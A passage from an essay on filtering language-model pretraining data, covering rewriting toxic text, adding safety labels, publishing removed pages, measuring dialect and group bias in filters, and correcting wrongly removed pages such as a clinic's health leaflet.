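Arnett and colleagues designed a scheme for old books and newspapers in which a language model, Llama 3.1, rewrites the most toxic passages. The Bowdlers' *Family Shakespeare* also altered offensive text, but Llama goes further. Thomas Bowdler toned down Iago's lines without reversing his view of Othello. When a passage contains nothing but a toxic belief, Llama rewrites all of it "in an anti-toxic manner". An 1890 newspaper column that demanded the expulsion of immigrants could enter the corpus as a plea for tolerance, written in the style of 1890.

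Arnett and colleagues don't report training a model on the rewritten text, so we don't know whether it makes a model safer. Llama took 205 minutes on one processor to score 100,000 passages, so it could search 30 million of the same length for ones to rewrite in about six weeks. Writing the new versions would take longer, but a large developer could probably afford it.

A greater worry is that rewriting may lose the writer's voice. Llama is instructed to preserve it, but nobody seems to have measured how well it does so for a dialect such as African American English (AAE). Changing the habitual "He be driving" to "He is driving" would alter the meaning as well as the sound. Some indirect evidence supports the concern. The models that Xu and colleagues made politer in 2021 tended to change the subject when an opening was in AAE. However, that study altered models rather than texts, and the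 models are old.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether a rewriter removes AAE along with abuse. They could give it harmless transcripts of AAE speakers and run the program that Deas and colleagues used to find 17 grammatical constructions, once before the rewriting and once after. A sharp fall in the number of constructions would mean that the rewriter was removing the dialect. Speakers of AAE should also read a sample, since the program can count constructions but can't measure whether the text still sounds like a real person.

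### Keeping the page with a label

A label can be for the people who use a corpus or for the model that learns from it. In the 2022 version of OSCAR, the labels are for users. Each document's metadata includes notes on its quality, so that users can decide which documents to keep.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes labels of the second kind. When its scoring system rates a passage as unsafe, a program inserts a special marker at random points, about 5 for every 100 tokens. Safe passages get none, so the model learns to associate the marker with unsafe text. When the model later writes an answer, a search procedure compares possible continuations and steers away from those in which the marker seems likely to come next. Arnett and colleagues mention that Google did something similar with PaLM 2 (2023), using scores from the toxicity classifier Perspective to add markers to part of the training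 text.

Labels keep all the text, but a wrong label can still do harm. If the scoring system marked the chlamydia leaflet as unsafe, the model would learn both the facts in it and that they belong to a dangerous subject. The search procedure might then steer the model away from giving those facts to anyone who asked. A reader can disagree with a dictionary editor who labels a word "taboo", but a model's only evidence against a label is the rest of its training text.

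The warnings that Arnett and colleagues planned for milder texts handle this better, because they give reasons in ordinary words. Llama writes each warning without information about why the classifier flagged the text, so that its assessment is independent. If Llama finds nothing wrong, its note saying so stays with the text. If the classifier flagged the leaflet by mistake, the new model would therefore be trained on both the leaflet and an explanation of why it is harmless.

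Labels are also easier to undo than deletions. A later team that disagrees with a label can ignore it or delete the page, but a team that receives a corpus without the page can't restore it.

### Publishing what the filter removed

Publishing the removed text lets other people find the mistakes, though it doesn't change what a model learns. Dodge and colleagues did this for C4 by releasing versions with and without the word-list filter. An anonymous compiler did something similar in Königsberg in 1861 by printing the omitted passages of the Talmud.

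An example from ROOTS shows why the removed text is worth reading. One of its cleaning rules deleted lines that appeared on many pages of a site, assuming they were menus or other boilerplate. When Laurençon and colleagues looked at examples in their viewing tool, they found that the rule had also removed much of one site's articles. The site had changed its addresses between crawls, so the same article appeared at several of them and its sentences looked like boilerplate. After they corrected this, the text kept from the site grew from 7 to 134 megabytes. The code implemented the rule correctly, so checking the code would not have revealed the problem.

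Publishing everything has drawbacks. About a third of what C4's list removed was in groups of largely sexual text, and any large set of web pages contains personal details and other people's copyrighted work. *Deep Ignorance*'s team kept its removed documents private as a precaution, which is sensible for hazardous biology. Arnett and colleagues instead released two million scored passages, knowing that some were toxic and that people might misuse them, because they thought openness was worth the risk.

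A sample avoids some of these problems. If 20% of the removed pages are harmless, 1,000 pages chosen at random will usually give an estimate within about three percentage points. But a sample that size contains too few pages from a small community to show much about them. By the 2021 audit's count, about 185,000 of C4's 30 million removed pages were in AAE, so 1,000 random pages would include about six. A builder who wants to know what happened to such pages has to deliberately sample more of them. Where even a sample is too risky, a searchable list of the removed addresses would at least let the clinic find out that its leaflet had been removed.

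### Who should control the list?

Neither Google's engineers nor the maintainers of the list they borrowed seem to have asked whether one use of "sex" should exclude a page from a corpus. A public list is still better than a secret one, because outsiders can read it and object. But the model's builder should be responsible for the decision to use the list, since only the builder knows what the model is for.

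*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* also argues that what to remove should depend on where people will use the model. It warns that someone could use its method to remove their opponents' views from training data. Any filter could be misused this way, and the misuse is easier to hide in a classifier than in a list of words.

Stranisci and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a list also publish how often it flags text about different groups. The test should use only harmless pages, so that pornography doesn't inflate the rates. If a filter wrongly flags 4% of harmless pages about one group and 2% of those about another, the usual sample-size formula gives about 1,100 pages per group to detect the difference four times out of five. At a minute a page, checking that they are harmless takes about 18 hours for each group. Pages written by members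 of a group need a separate test and are harder to find, but the "About" pages that Lucy and colleagues collected are a good place to start.

Stranisci and colleagues also want builders to consult the people concerned, because they think a program alone can't decide what counts as erasing a group. ROOTS consulted native speakers, which probably kept a lot of ordinary words off its lists. But this doesn't solve the problem for dialects, because a native speaker of English can know very little about African American English.

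The people consulted will often disagree. The two students who read flagged sentences for Stranisci and colleagues cited racial objectification as a reason to remove 32 of them and the representation of a group as a reason to keep 37. Their judgements of material about sex work were also mixed. Members of insulted groups agreed hardly better than chance about many posts that contained reclaimed slurs. A builder may therefore never get a verdict from a whole community, and many members would reject the answer a single organisation gave.

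It helps to ask people about actual pages rather than words in the abstract, and to publish how their opinions divided. When opinions are split, keeping the page with a label seems the better default, because a later developer can still remove the page. Someone the page insults may reasonably find this unsatisfactory.

All this costs money. Large developers can afford it, but the builders of a small model like Fietje may have little to spare. The most useful steps are also the cheapest. Taking ambiguous words off the list costs almost nothing, and reading a few hundred matches takes about a day. The second stage in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the computing bill.

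There also has to be a way to correct mistakes. For the clinic with the leaflet, a workable procedure would be:

1. The clinic searches the list of removed addresses and finds its page, with the word that caused the removal.
2. It sends an objection, and someone at the project reads the page.
3. If the objection is sound, the project restores the page and checks a sample of other pages that the same word removed.
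4. The next version of the corpus uses the corrected list, and its notes describe the change.

The third step matters most, because few page owners will complain and those who do are unlikely to be typical. The fourth is necessary because correcting a list doesn't update existing copies of it, such as the fixed one in C4's build script.

Correcting the corpus doesn't change a model already trained on the old version, but the developer may not have to start again. Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model falls behind mostly early in training, and conclude that a developer could teach it the missing material fairly efficiently afterwards. They suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a complete one, much as the Church licensed physicians in good standing to read prohibited books. That may be sensible for dangerous biology, but for sexual health it would exclude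 the teenagers the leaflet was written for, who are unlikely to qualify as trusted users.
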